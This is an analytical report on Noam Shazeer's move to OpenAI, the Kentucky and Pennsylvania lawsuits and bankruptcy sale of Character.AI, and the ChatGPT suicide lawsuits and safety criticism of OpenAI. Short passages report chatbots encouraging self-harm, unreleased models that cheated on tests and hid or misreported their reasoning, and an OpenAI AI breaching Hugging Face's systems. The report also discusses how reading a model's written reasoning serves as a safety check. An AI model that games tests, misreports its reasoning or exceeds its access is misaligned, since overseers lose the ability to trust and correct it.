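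Shazeer's silence is weak evidence that he has learned nothing, because any lawyer would advise him not to discuss what he might have done differently while Kentucky's lawsuit is pending. OpenAI was freer to speak, though it also faced lawsuits. Without mentioning Character.AI, it could have announced what Shazeer would be in charge of and who would decide whether a model built on his research was safe for teenagers.

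## State lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy in 2026

On 8 January 2026, the day after Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's case, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas. The families' settlements did not bind the state, so both founders remained defendants. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October and chose a buyer for its app in December. Bankruptcy limits what anyone can recover from the company, but it does not protect Shazeer, who had joined OpenAI by then.

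### Kentucky's five claims

Kentucky attorney general Russell Coleman sued Character.AI, but not Google, in Franklin Circuit Court, a state court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The families had sued over harm to particular children, but Coleman is enforcing consumer-protection and privacy laws for the public, so he can win penalties without proving that a chatbot caused anyone's death. Character.AI also can't push him into arbitration, as A.F. says it did to her family, because the state never accepted its terms of use.

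The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains five counts. Count I, the broadest, accuses the defendants of deceiving consumers by presenting Character.AI as safe and suitable for children, and by using people's chats to improve the model without their consent. Count II accuses them of unfairly collecting and profiting from children's data. Count III concerns a new privacy law that requires companies to get a parent's consent before handling data from a child they know is under 13. The law had taken effect only a week earlier, so Coleman asks the court to declare that the company will violate it by continuing its existing practices. Count IV alleges violations of other state privacy laws and the Kentucky constitution, and Count V is for unjust enrichment.

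Count I is probably the strongest because the company made specific promises. By early 2024 its website stated that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Count IV looks the weakest. One of the laws it cites covers notifying people of data leaks, and another covers cloud services for schools, but Coleman alleges neither a leak nor any work for schools.

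Coleman wants $2,000 for each willful violation of the consumer-protection law, the defendants' profits from the alleged wrongdoing, and a permanent order against the practices. The penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted one for each of 10,000 Kentucky users, for example, the penalty would be $20 million.

He also anticipates a defence under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He argues that the law does not apply because the company's own model wrote the Characters' replies. This argument is persuasive, but it would also strengthen the free-speech defence the company tried in Florida. That defence would do little against Count I, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

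### The allegations against the founders

Coleman repeats Garcia's allegation that Shazeer designed and wrote much of the model. He also alleges that Shazeer used his reputation to raise money for the company, approved the product's release, and had direct control over safety, app design and data collection. Coleman's allegations about De Freitas, the company's former president, are similar but less detailed. In one passage about De Freitas, he blames the harm in Kentucky on "Shazeer's personal decisions", apparently because someone copied the text from the passage about Shazeer. In the parts of the January complaint that are not blacked out, Coleman does not identify a safeguard that either man considered and rejected.

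Much of the case against the founders is about what they knew. Like Garcia, Coleman cites the LaMDA paper that both men co-wrote, but he also draws on its list of unfinished safety work. He alleges that they opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022 without completing that work. This is a fair criticism, because the founders had reason to know that existing methods had gaps. But the paper had sixty authors, and its list of future research did not commit two of them to finishing the work before launching a product.

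Another part of the argument gets the order of events wrong. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA showed signs of sentience. Coleman alleges that Google's executives then decided not to release LaMDA, and that Shazeer and De Freitas left to start their company despite knowing about the concerns. They had left in late 2021, so Lemoine's claim cannot be evidence of what they knew at the time. The mistake does not defeat the argument, because Google had already refused to release the chatbot while they worked there, and they could have learned from the Lemoine affair in the three months before their own launch.

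Coleman also alleges that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release", but he gives no source for those words. Shazeer spoke much more mildly about Google's caution in the No Priors interview, which Coleman quotes elsewhere.

Count I depends partly on what the defendants told the public. Coleman's list of misleading assurances includes only one by Shazeer, who said in January 2023 that Character.AI would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". This was a hopeful prediction, though it could have reassured a worried parent. The website's promises are better evidence because the company made them while Shazeer was chief executive, but Coleman would still have to show that he was responsible for them. Three other statements on the list came from Karandeep Anand, who was running the company in 2025, so they are not evidence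 against the founders.

In the same January 2023 interview, Shazeer compared developing language models to chemistry "in the days of alchemy", when people tried things to see what happened. Coleman uses the remark to support his description of Character.AI as an uncontrolled experiment on Kentucky's residents. Shazeer, however, was describing how little anyone understood language models, and many researchers would have agreed with him.

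In remarks quoted in LegalReader's *Kentucky Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* (2026), Coleman dated the suicide of a 13-year-old Colorado girl to 2025, which would put it after Shazeer's departure. The girl was evidently Juliana Peralta, who died in November 2023, as Coleman's complaint correctly states.

The founders may object, as they did in Florida, that the court has no power over them because they live in California. Coleman alleges that they personally released the product to consumers in all fifty states and expected people in Kentucky to use it. He also alleges that they and the company were alter egos of one another, the theory Conway left undecided.

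No motion by either founder or ruling on the claims has come to light. *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), published on 7 December by a small website called Bot Mutiny, found no answer to the complaint in the material its writers had reviewed. They did not contact the company and could have missed a filing.

### The chats Kentucky disclosed in October

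Coleman blacked out many details in January because his office had obtained some of them from the company under a confidentiality agreement. On 7 October he filed the full text and gave it to Reuters. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) described several of the examples. One Character insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and advised them to starve themselves. Another encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm.

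In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a Character had mocked their mental illness and told them to kill themselves. The help centre replied with an automated message promising to look into it. Coleman also cites a complaint a minor sent the company that June.

The quoted chats date from 2025, after both founders had left, so they have little bearing on Shazeer. They are more damaging to his successors, who had already introduced their new protections. The company had been sued over a child's suicide five months before the March email, so sending an automated reply to a message like that is hard to excuse.

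As Horwitz pointed out, the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Coleman alleges that some of the users were children but does not give everyone's age. If investigators produced any of the chats by testing the Characters, those chats would show what the product could do, but not what ordinary users encountered. The March email does not have this problem if it came from an ordinary user, but it contains the user's account of the chat, not the company's record.

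Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get similar replies from the service in October 2026 and couldn't. That is some evidence of improvement, but one journalist's test does not prove that the problem had gone away.

### Pennsylvania's case over false doctors

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as doctors. Coleman had already alleged that Characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors gave mental health advice to minors. In December 2024, the company had decided to keep such Characters and strengthen its warnings that users should not rely on them for professional advice.

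A state can use the chat itself to prove that a chatbot claimed to be a doctor, which is much easier than proving that the chat made someone ill. Character.AI's best defence is probably its warnings, but it is doubtful how much they help when the chatbot contradicts them.

That month, the Bloomberg Government commentary *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described attorneys general as moving from inquiries to enforcement. Character.AI therefore faced the prospect of more lawsuits like Kentucky's, even after settling with the families.

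### Why the company filed for bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It planned to sell all or most of its assets, and said it would close the platform if nobody made a workable offer to keep it running.

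Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026).

Character.AI was losing money long before anyone sued, so its safety failures may not fully explain the bankruptcy. Garcia's 2024 estimate put its costs, much of which would have been for computing, at more than twenty times its subscription income. That gap presumably narrowed after the company decided to rely more on other firms' models. But the lawsuits must have worsened its finances. The company had to pay lawyers, probably contributed to the settlements, and stopped offering open-ended chat to teenagers. It also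 needed new investors to cover its losses, and few would have wanted to buy into a company that several states were investigating.

Coleman's disclosures came five days before the filing, but they probably did not cause it. On 18 September, Character.AI signed an agreement to provide services to Disney, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and the court papers treat that agreement and the sale as a single deal. So the company was probably preparing to sell by mid-September.

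### The attorneys general and the auction rules

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general sent the bankruptcy court a notice about how a sale could affect users. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explained that the company held users' private conversations about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. Illinois and several other states had been investigating the company since Garcia sued, and had found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy laws.

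The attorneys general wanted any sale to include protections for children and for users' privacy. They were especially concerned that a new owner could remove the limits on teenagers' access, because the company had adopted them voluntarily. Coleman had made the same point in January. He had also complained that teenagers could still use Stories, a feature he alleged showed explicit relationships and violence. These concerns are sensible because a buyer would need to make money from a service that had been unprofitable.

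They first fought over the rules of the auction. Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to the company's technology and some other assets. It was the "stalking horse", a bidder that agrees to a price in advance to set the auction's minimum. In return, Disney would get $700,000 if the company chose another bidder, and rival bids had to be at least $21.7 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*.

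A coalition of states objected to the rules, as did the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. By Rijo's count, 40 states and the District of Columbia eventually joined the states' objections. At a hearing on 30 October, the court indicated that it would overrule the objections, and it approved the rules on 4 November. The company did make two concessions to the states. It removed a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale, and it moved the auction back by about a week. Florida continued to object.

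The decision covered how to run the auction but did not settle whether a sale would protect children. The rules allowed some objections to a new buyer once the company had chosen one.

### Who bought the app

On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, website, brand and AI models. The company valued the bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the cash part is $24.7 million and the deal covers 21 million user accounts. Disney won the licence and other assets it had bid for, at its original price of $20 million.

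Little is known about the main buyer, Smirks and Pangs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that it was formed only in November and belongs to Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm. Companies often set up a new entity for a purchase, so this is not suspicious in itself. But Smirks and Pangs has no history of protecting users that regulators could examine. It has promised to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", though the families would probably dispute that Character.AI had such standards.

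The company denied reports that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and needed the accounts so that people could continue their chats. It also promised not to transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. This protects minors only if the company knows which users are minors. A 14-year-old who registered as an adult and got past the company's age checks would have their account transferred with the adults'. The company did not explain in its announcement what will happen to the minors' data that is not transferred, some of which could be evidence in a lawsuit.

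The two bids total about $52 million, roughly 2% of the $2.5 billion at which the Google deal valued the company in August 2024. This comparison exaggerates the fall in value, because Google was paying largely for Shazeer and his colleagues, who were no longer at the company when the bids were made. Still, it suggests that little of the company's earlier value lay in the app.

Both sales need the court's approval. The company said the hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December and that it expected to complete both deals around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a company called Immersive Holdings can buy the platform instead.

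### What Disney bought

Disney was an unexpected bidder because it had demanded in the autumn of 2025 that Character.AI remove all Disney characters. Coleman quotes Disney's complaint that some of the chatbots were "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children". A year later, Disney was buying a permanent licence to the company's technology. It also hired Anand, the former chief executive, and 66 staff.

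Disney could want the technology and still hate what users did with it, since it could decide for itself which characters to offer and to whom. But the arrangement looks a lot like Google's in 2024, when a much larger company also took a licence and key staff and left the app behind. One difference is that Anand was in charge when Character.AI stopped teenagers from chatting freely with Characters, so his safety record differs from Shazeer's.

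Besides the licence, Disney is buying what the company called "certain Company claims", which the announcement does not identify. In bankruptcy, the phrase ordinarily means the company's legal claims against others, so it would not cover Kentucky's claims against Shazeer, which belong to the state. It could in theory cover a claim by the company against its former executives, for example for mismanagement, but nothing in the announcement connects the sale to the founders.

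Disney more likely wants to protect itself. It had dealings with Character.AI shortly before the bankruptcy, including an agreement to pay for some things in advance, and creditors sometimes try to undo such transactions. Buying the company's claims against Disney, or against the employees it hired, would prevent anyone from using them later. The proposed court order for the sale also includes releases, which are promises to give up legal claims. The company can release its own claims but not Kentucky's.

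### Claims against the company and its founders

When a company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it stop automatically. Anyone suing it has to file a claim in the bankruptcy instead and compete with lenders, suppliers and other creditors for whatever money there is. If Character.AI still owed families anything under the January settlements, they would be creditors too. At least one other child, identified as A.D., filed a statement in the case through a guardian.

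Even if Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales would bring in about $44.7 million, less than the company's lowest estimate of its debts. The lawyers and bankers handling the bankruptcy also get paid before most other creditors. Unless the company has substantial other assets, many creditors will probably receive only part of what it owes them.

The automatic halt has an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky can therefore probably continue its case against the company and ask the state court to set a penalty, but it would have to collect the money through the bankruptcy. An order requiring the company to change its app would also achieve little once someone else owned the app. Coleman asked for an order that would bind the company's successors, but the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, which usually means a buyer does not inherit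 the seller's lawsuits. Smirks and Pangs would still have to obey Kentucky's laws from the day it took over.

The halt normally does not protect Shazeer or De Freitas, because it covers the company that filed, not its founders. A bankruptcy judge can extend it to executives in unusual circumstances, such as when the company would have to pay any judgment against them. No such order has come to light in this case. The founders also cannot count on the bankruptcy to wipe out claims against them. In a 2024 case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court ruled that a Chapter 11 plan cannot release people who are not bankrupt from claims against them unless the people holding those claims consent.

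The bankruptcy may make the founders more important to Kentucky's case, because Shazeer could afford a penalty that the company could not. He received an estimated $750 million to $1 billion from the 2024 deal, at least fourteen times the combined price of the two sales. To win a penalty from him, Kentucky would have to prove that he personally broke its laws, and the chats it disclosed in October won't help with that.

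## OpenAI's safety reputation before and after the hire

OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over suicides when it hired Shazeer. By June 2026 more than a dozen individuals and families were suing the company over deaths and breakdowns they blamed on ChatGPT, and prominent employees had left complaining that it neglected safety. Since then eight states have sued it, the man who led the writing of its safety reports has resigned, and employees have told a reporter that its strongest models may be too dangerous to release. With so much else happening, it is hard to tell whether hiring Shazeer changed anyone's opinion of the company.

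### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed against the company and Altman in a San Francisco state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They allege that it later gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his parents how he felt.

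The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and nobody acted. They say that before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, the company removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicide. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, the couple later amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. As evidence, they cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

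OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility. In November 2025, it replied that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, had looked for information elsewhere, and had got around ChatGPT's warnings by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted. These referrals show that ChatGPT had some protection, but they only partly help OpenAI's defence, because they also show that it detected signs of danger each time and continued the conversation.

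In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represented the families suing Character.AI, helped bring seven more cases on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs alleged ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, even when they had no history of mental illness.

In early February 2026, a San Francisco judge approved a request to coordinate the California cases under one judge. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, while the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. The difference may come from a case that the lawyers had put on their list without properly notifying the court, which the judge's *Order Re* (2026) mentions in a footnote. Some plaintiffs are suing over psychological harm they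 suffered themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), so the cases are not all about deaths, despite MLex's headline.

The coordinated cases concern GPT-4o and came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. Like Garcia, the plaintiffs argue that the chatbot is a defective product. Coordination saves time when cases raise similar questions, but it doesn't mean the judge thought the claims were true.

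More cases followed. On 11 June, six days before Shazeer's announcement, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Harrison Dupré's figure of "more than a dozen" lawsuits that month was therefore reasonable, and perhaps a little low.

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued and the same month the FTC began its inquiry into companion chatbots. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) explained that parents who use the controls also receive safety notifications about their teenager's use of ChatGPT. The company also planned to let adults choose a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if they seemed to need support.

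OpenAI was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It had acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. A model that responds well to the first mention of suicide may respond badly to the fiftieth, and a test with only one question and one answer would miss the problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that since GPT-5.3 it had run "dynamic" mental health tests before releasing models.

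There is little public evidence of how well these measures work. OpenAI wrote that it had seen "encouraging engagement from families" but did not say how many parents used the controls or how often they received an alert. Parental controls also require parents to know that their child uses the chatbot. The parents of J.F. and T.S. did not know at first that their children used Character.AI.

Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with Characters. OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT, and has a better reason to than Character.AI did, since many of them use it for schoolwork and a ban would stop useful as well as dangerous uses. But the more OpenAI relies on this argument, the more it needs to show that its protections work for a teenager who starts with homework and ends up confiding in the chatbot, as Adam Raine allegedly did.

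OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" until the facts emerge in court. That is fair, because a complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. But the company could publish figures on its safeguards without discussing any particular family.

### How the allegations compare with those against Character.AI

In the cases against each company, a chatbot allegedly became someone's closest confidant and kept the conversation going after the person mentioned suicide. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them, and J.F.'s mother says a Character did the same to her son. Both companies added important protections soon after a parent sued.

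Sexual role-play with minors was central to the cases against Character.AI but is not among the main allegations in the coordinated suits against OpenAI. Every family that settled with Character.AI had sued over a child, while most plaintiffs in the seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 were adults or the relatives of adults.

The families accused Character.AI mainly of never building basic protections, while the Raines accuse OpenAI of building them and then removing some. If the Raines are right, OpenAI's conduct was worse in one way, because a company that removes a safeguard must already have thought about the danger. But OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to seek help, whereas Juliana Peralta's parents allege that Character.AI never directed her to any help.

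The number of lawsuits is a poor way to compare the products. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, while Character.AI had 3.5 million daily visitors two years earlier. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations that suggested suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT always responded well, so each family that sues has to show what ChatGPT did wrong in a particular conversation. A small flaw in ChatGPT could also affect many vulnerable people.

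Shazeer had no part in the decisions at issue in the GPT-4o cases. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, when he was still running Character.AI.

### OpenAI's grade in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results on nine AI companies and sent each a survey. OpenAI was one of five that replied. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They considered 37 indicators in six domains but could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall score.

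| Domain | Number of indicators | Examples of what the experts considered | OpenAI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities; outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; privacy; major incidents; military use | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures and reduces risks | C+ |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | D+ |
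| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection of whistleblowers | C |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models; incident reports; positions on AI laws | B- |

OpenAI scored 2.28 overall, behind Anthropic's 2.66 and ahead of Google DeepMind's 2.01. Its grade fell to a C from a C+ in the previous edition. The drop means little, because OpenAI missed the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by only 0.02 points, and one sentence in the index still lists its grade as C+. The lack of any grade above a C+ is more worrying, and it suggests that OpenAI's second place reflects the weakness of the field as much as its own efforts.

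The experts praised OpenAI for testing a broad range of risks and working with outside testers. They were more critical of its record of actual harm, and cited the Raines' allegation that the company had removed safeguards. They also received evidence about a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Months earlier, twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. The company banned the account but did not alert the police because it judged that there was no credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologised and promised to make it easier for staff to refer such cases.

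The institute also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the risks of new models. AInauten's commentator had asked how much power OpenAI's safety teams have when they get in the way of growth. Part of the answer is that they can advise against a release, but the company's leaders can go ahead anyway. This is not unusual in business, but it makes OpenAI's safety depend heavily on the judgement of a few people.

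Another of the index's criticisms was that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because a competitor might not pause. This was the main point of Axios' report on the index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

None of the 37 indicators concerns whom a company hires. The closest cover safety culture, such as whether employees feel able to report their concerns. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two weeks before Shazeer announced his move, so OpenAI's lower grade cannot be a reaction to the hire.

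The index does list Shazeer as a defendant in the Character.AI lawsuits, but under Google DeepMind. The experts cited those lawsuits when they graded Google, although Google insists that Character.AI was a separate company. The indicator covers incidents involving each company's products, so the lawsuits will probably stay on Google's record even though Shazeer has left. This is a sensible way to grade companies, but it leaves a gap, because an executive can run a company that families sue over their children's deaths and then move to another lab without affecting that lab's grade.

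### Complaints from OpenAI's staff

Employees had criticised OpenAI's attitude to safety long before June 2026. Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), resigned in May 2024, as reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment team" that Leike helped lead and that was meant to keep future AI under control. The team received only 1% to 2%, according to New Yorker reporting summarised by the business newsletter Tech Brew in April 2026. Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional ...", but said OpenAI would still run safety projects.

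In February 2026, at least four more senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI quit publicly within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). By the time Shazeer arrived, people who followed the industry had been hearing for two years that OpenAI put products first. The departures at its rivals suggest that the problem was not unique to OpenAI.

The most notable resignation since the hire is David Robinson's. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, and he explained his reasons for leaving in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. He thinks AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear power plant. A week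 later he told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

OpenAI follows what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its protections in response. Robinson's main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the models become more capable. As an example, he cited OpenAI's own AI breaching the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

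There is a good case for iterative deployment, because people use chatbots in ways no laboratory can predict and a company may learn more from a limited release than from another month of tests. But this works only if the early failures are small enough to recover from. Better safeguards in the next version don't help a family whose child has died, so Robinson's criticism is persuasive for products that vulnerable people use.

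Robinson's description of OpenAI closely resembles Shazeer's remark, which Harrison Dupré criticised, about releasing Character.AI early and leaving people to find uses for it. One difference is that OpenAI says it looks for harm after a release, while Shazeer was talking about finding good uses. Still, anyone who worries about his attitude to launching products could have had the same worry about OpenAI before it hired him.

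OpenAI responded to Robinson's resignation by saying that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This does not answer his complaint about the order in which the company does things, since OpenAI could improve its safeguards after every failure and he would still be right. Robinson is only one former employee, but he worked there for three and a half years and saw the launches from the inside, so his opinion deserves more weight than most outsiders'.

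In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some had learned to cheat to get higher scores, and some hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

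An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman had also publicly praised a proposal by his chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry. These responses are more substantial than the one to Robinson, though saying that the requirements "could" slow releases does not commit the company to any delay.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not say how many work at each company. Her report is good evidence that the fear is widespread, but not that OpenAI is more careless than Anthropic. The kind of danger it describes also had little to do with Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly harmed lonely teenagers without being especially powerful.

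Shazeer's new job could still affect the problem Mills describes. Researchers often check a model's safety by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A new architecture could make those checks harder by letting a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, or easier by keeping its reasoning readable. There is no public evidence that Shazeer is working on either kind of architecture. He had been at OpenAI for five months at most when Mills's article appeared, so he is unlikely to have had much influence on the design of the models that frightened his colleagues.

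### New lawsuits since June

On 14 October, attorneys general in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. They allege harm to children and adults who used ChatGPT, according to *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The lawsuits are a serious threat to the company, but Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages in their complaints are identical. The suits therefore don't amount to eight independent investigations reaching the same conclusion.

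Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026) brought three of them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. He died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls, so his case may be better evidence than Adam Raine's of whether the company's newer protections work. That depends partly on whether his parents had switched the controls on.

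The boy's death also came two months before OpenAI announced that it had hired Shazeer. Like the GPT-4o cases, it is part of a safety record that other people at the company created.

### Whether the hire changed OpenAI's reputation

Measuring the effect of the hire would require something like a survey of AI researchers before and after June, or figures on how many people turned down jobs at OpenAI and why. It is unclear whether anyone has collected such data. The known complaints from Robinson and Mills's sources are about rushed launches, uncontrollable models and executives' priorities, and people could have made all of them even if Shazeer had stayed at Google.

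The hire may have had an effect that went unreported, since employees who disliked it would have had good reasons to keep quiet. They would have been criticising a new colleague whom their chief executive had publicly welcomed, and they may also have worried about their jobs. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has linked those dismissals to Shazeer, but they could make employees wary of talking to reporters.

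Outsiders who thought less of OpenAI might not have said so either. A researcher who decides not to apply for a job rarely announces it, and a parent who stops a child from using ChatGPT doesn't usually explain why. Lawyers suing over a conversation in 2025 have little reason to bring up someone who joined the company the following year.

Even if OpenAI's reputation fell after June, it would be very hard to tell how much of the fall was due to hiring Shazeer. The Hugging Face breach, Robinson's resignation and the states' lawsuits all gave people new reasons to distrust the company, and each received far more attention than one critical article in Futurism. People who already thought OpenAI was careless may also have seen the hire as another example.

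The hire's effect on OpenAI's safety reputation probably depended on what people meant by safety. Shazeer's record matters most to people who worry about chatbots' effects on children, and many of them could already judge OpenAI by *Raine v. OpenAI*. Researchers who worry about losing control of powerful AI may have cared less about what happened at Character.AI than about whether Shazeer's next architecture would make models harder to monitor.

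## What a past safety record says about a new hire

Nobody has measured whether hiring Shazeer changed OpenAI's reputation. Judging whether it should have requires separating his record from Character.AI's. The company continued operating for more than two years after he left in August 2024, and at least three people have led it since: Dominic Perella, Karandeep Anand and Colin Adams, whom *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* names as chief executive.

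### Which failures belong to his time in charge

The table lists the main harms and failures that families, states, journalists and campaigners have alleged. The two deaths and the bankruptcy are established facts, but no court has found that the chatbots caused either death.

| Date | Harm or failure | Under Shazeer? | What the chief executive controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to October 2024 | No pop-up warning in response to talk of suicide | Yes, except the last two months | Whether to launch without one, and when to add it |
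| April to November 2023 | Characters allegedly encouraged J.F., 15, to harm himself and turned him against his parents | Yes | Filters for self-harm |
| April 2023 to February 2024 | Sexual role-play with Sewell Setzer, 14, who died by suicide | Yes | Age checks, filters, alerts |
| May 2023 to mid-2024 | App rated for ages 12 and over, with no real age check | Yes | Age limits and how to enforce them |
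| August to November 2023 | No help allegedly offered to Juliana Peralta, 13, who mentioned suicide 55 times and died | Yes | Detecting danger and referring users to help |
| About 2023 to 2024 | Alleged sexual conversations with B.R., who was nine when she started | Mostly | Age checks |
| Until December 2024 | Alleged sexual role-play with "Nina", 15 | Unclear | Filters, age checks |
| Until August 2025 | Alleged obscene conversations with "T.S.", 13 | Unclear | Filters, age checks |
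| Autumn 2024 | Characters devoted to paedophilia, suicide and school shootings | No, though users may have made some earlier | Shazeer: letting users publish freely. Successors: finding and removing the Characters |
| March 2025 | Automated reply to a user who reported that a Character had told them to kill themselves | No | Handling of complaints |
| September 2025 | More than 600 harmful exchanges in tests by adults posing as children | No | The teenage model and its filters |
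| May 2026 | Pennsylvania's lawsuit over Characters posing as doctors | No, though "psychologist" Characters existed from early on | Whether to allow such Characters |
| October 2026 | Bankruptcy | No | Successors: costs and revenue. Shazeer: the terms on which he left |

Shazeer's safety record consists mainly of safeguards his service lacked, because a chief executive does not choose what a chatbot writes to a particular child. For almost two years he ran a service open to 13-year-olds that had no suicide warning or real age check. Whether that was negligent is still undecided.

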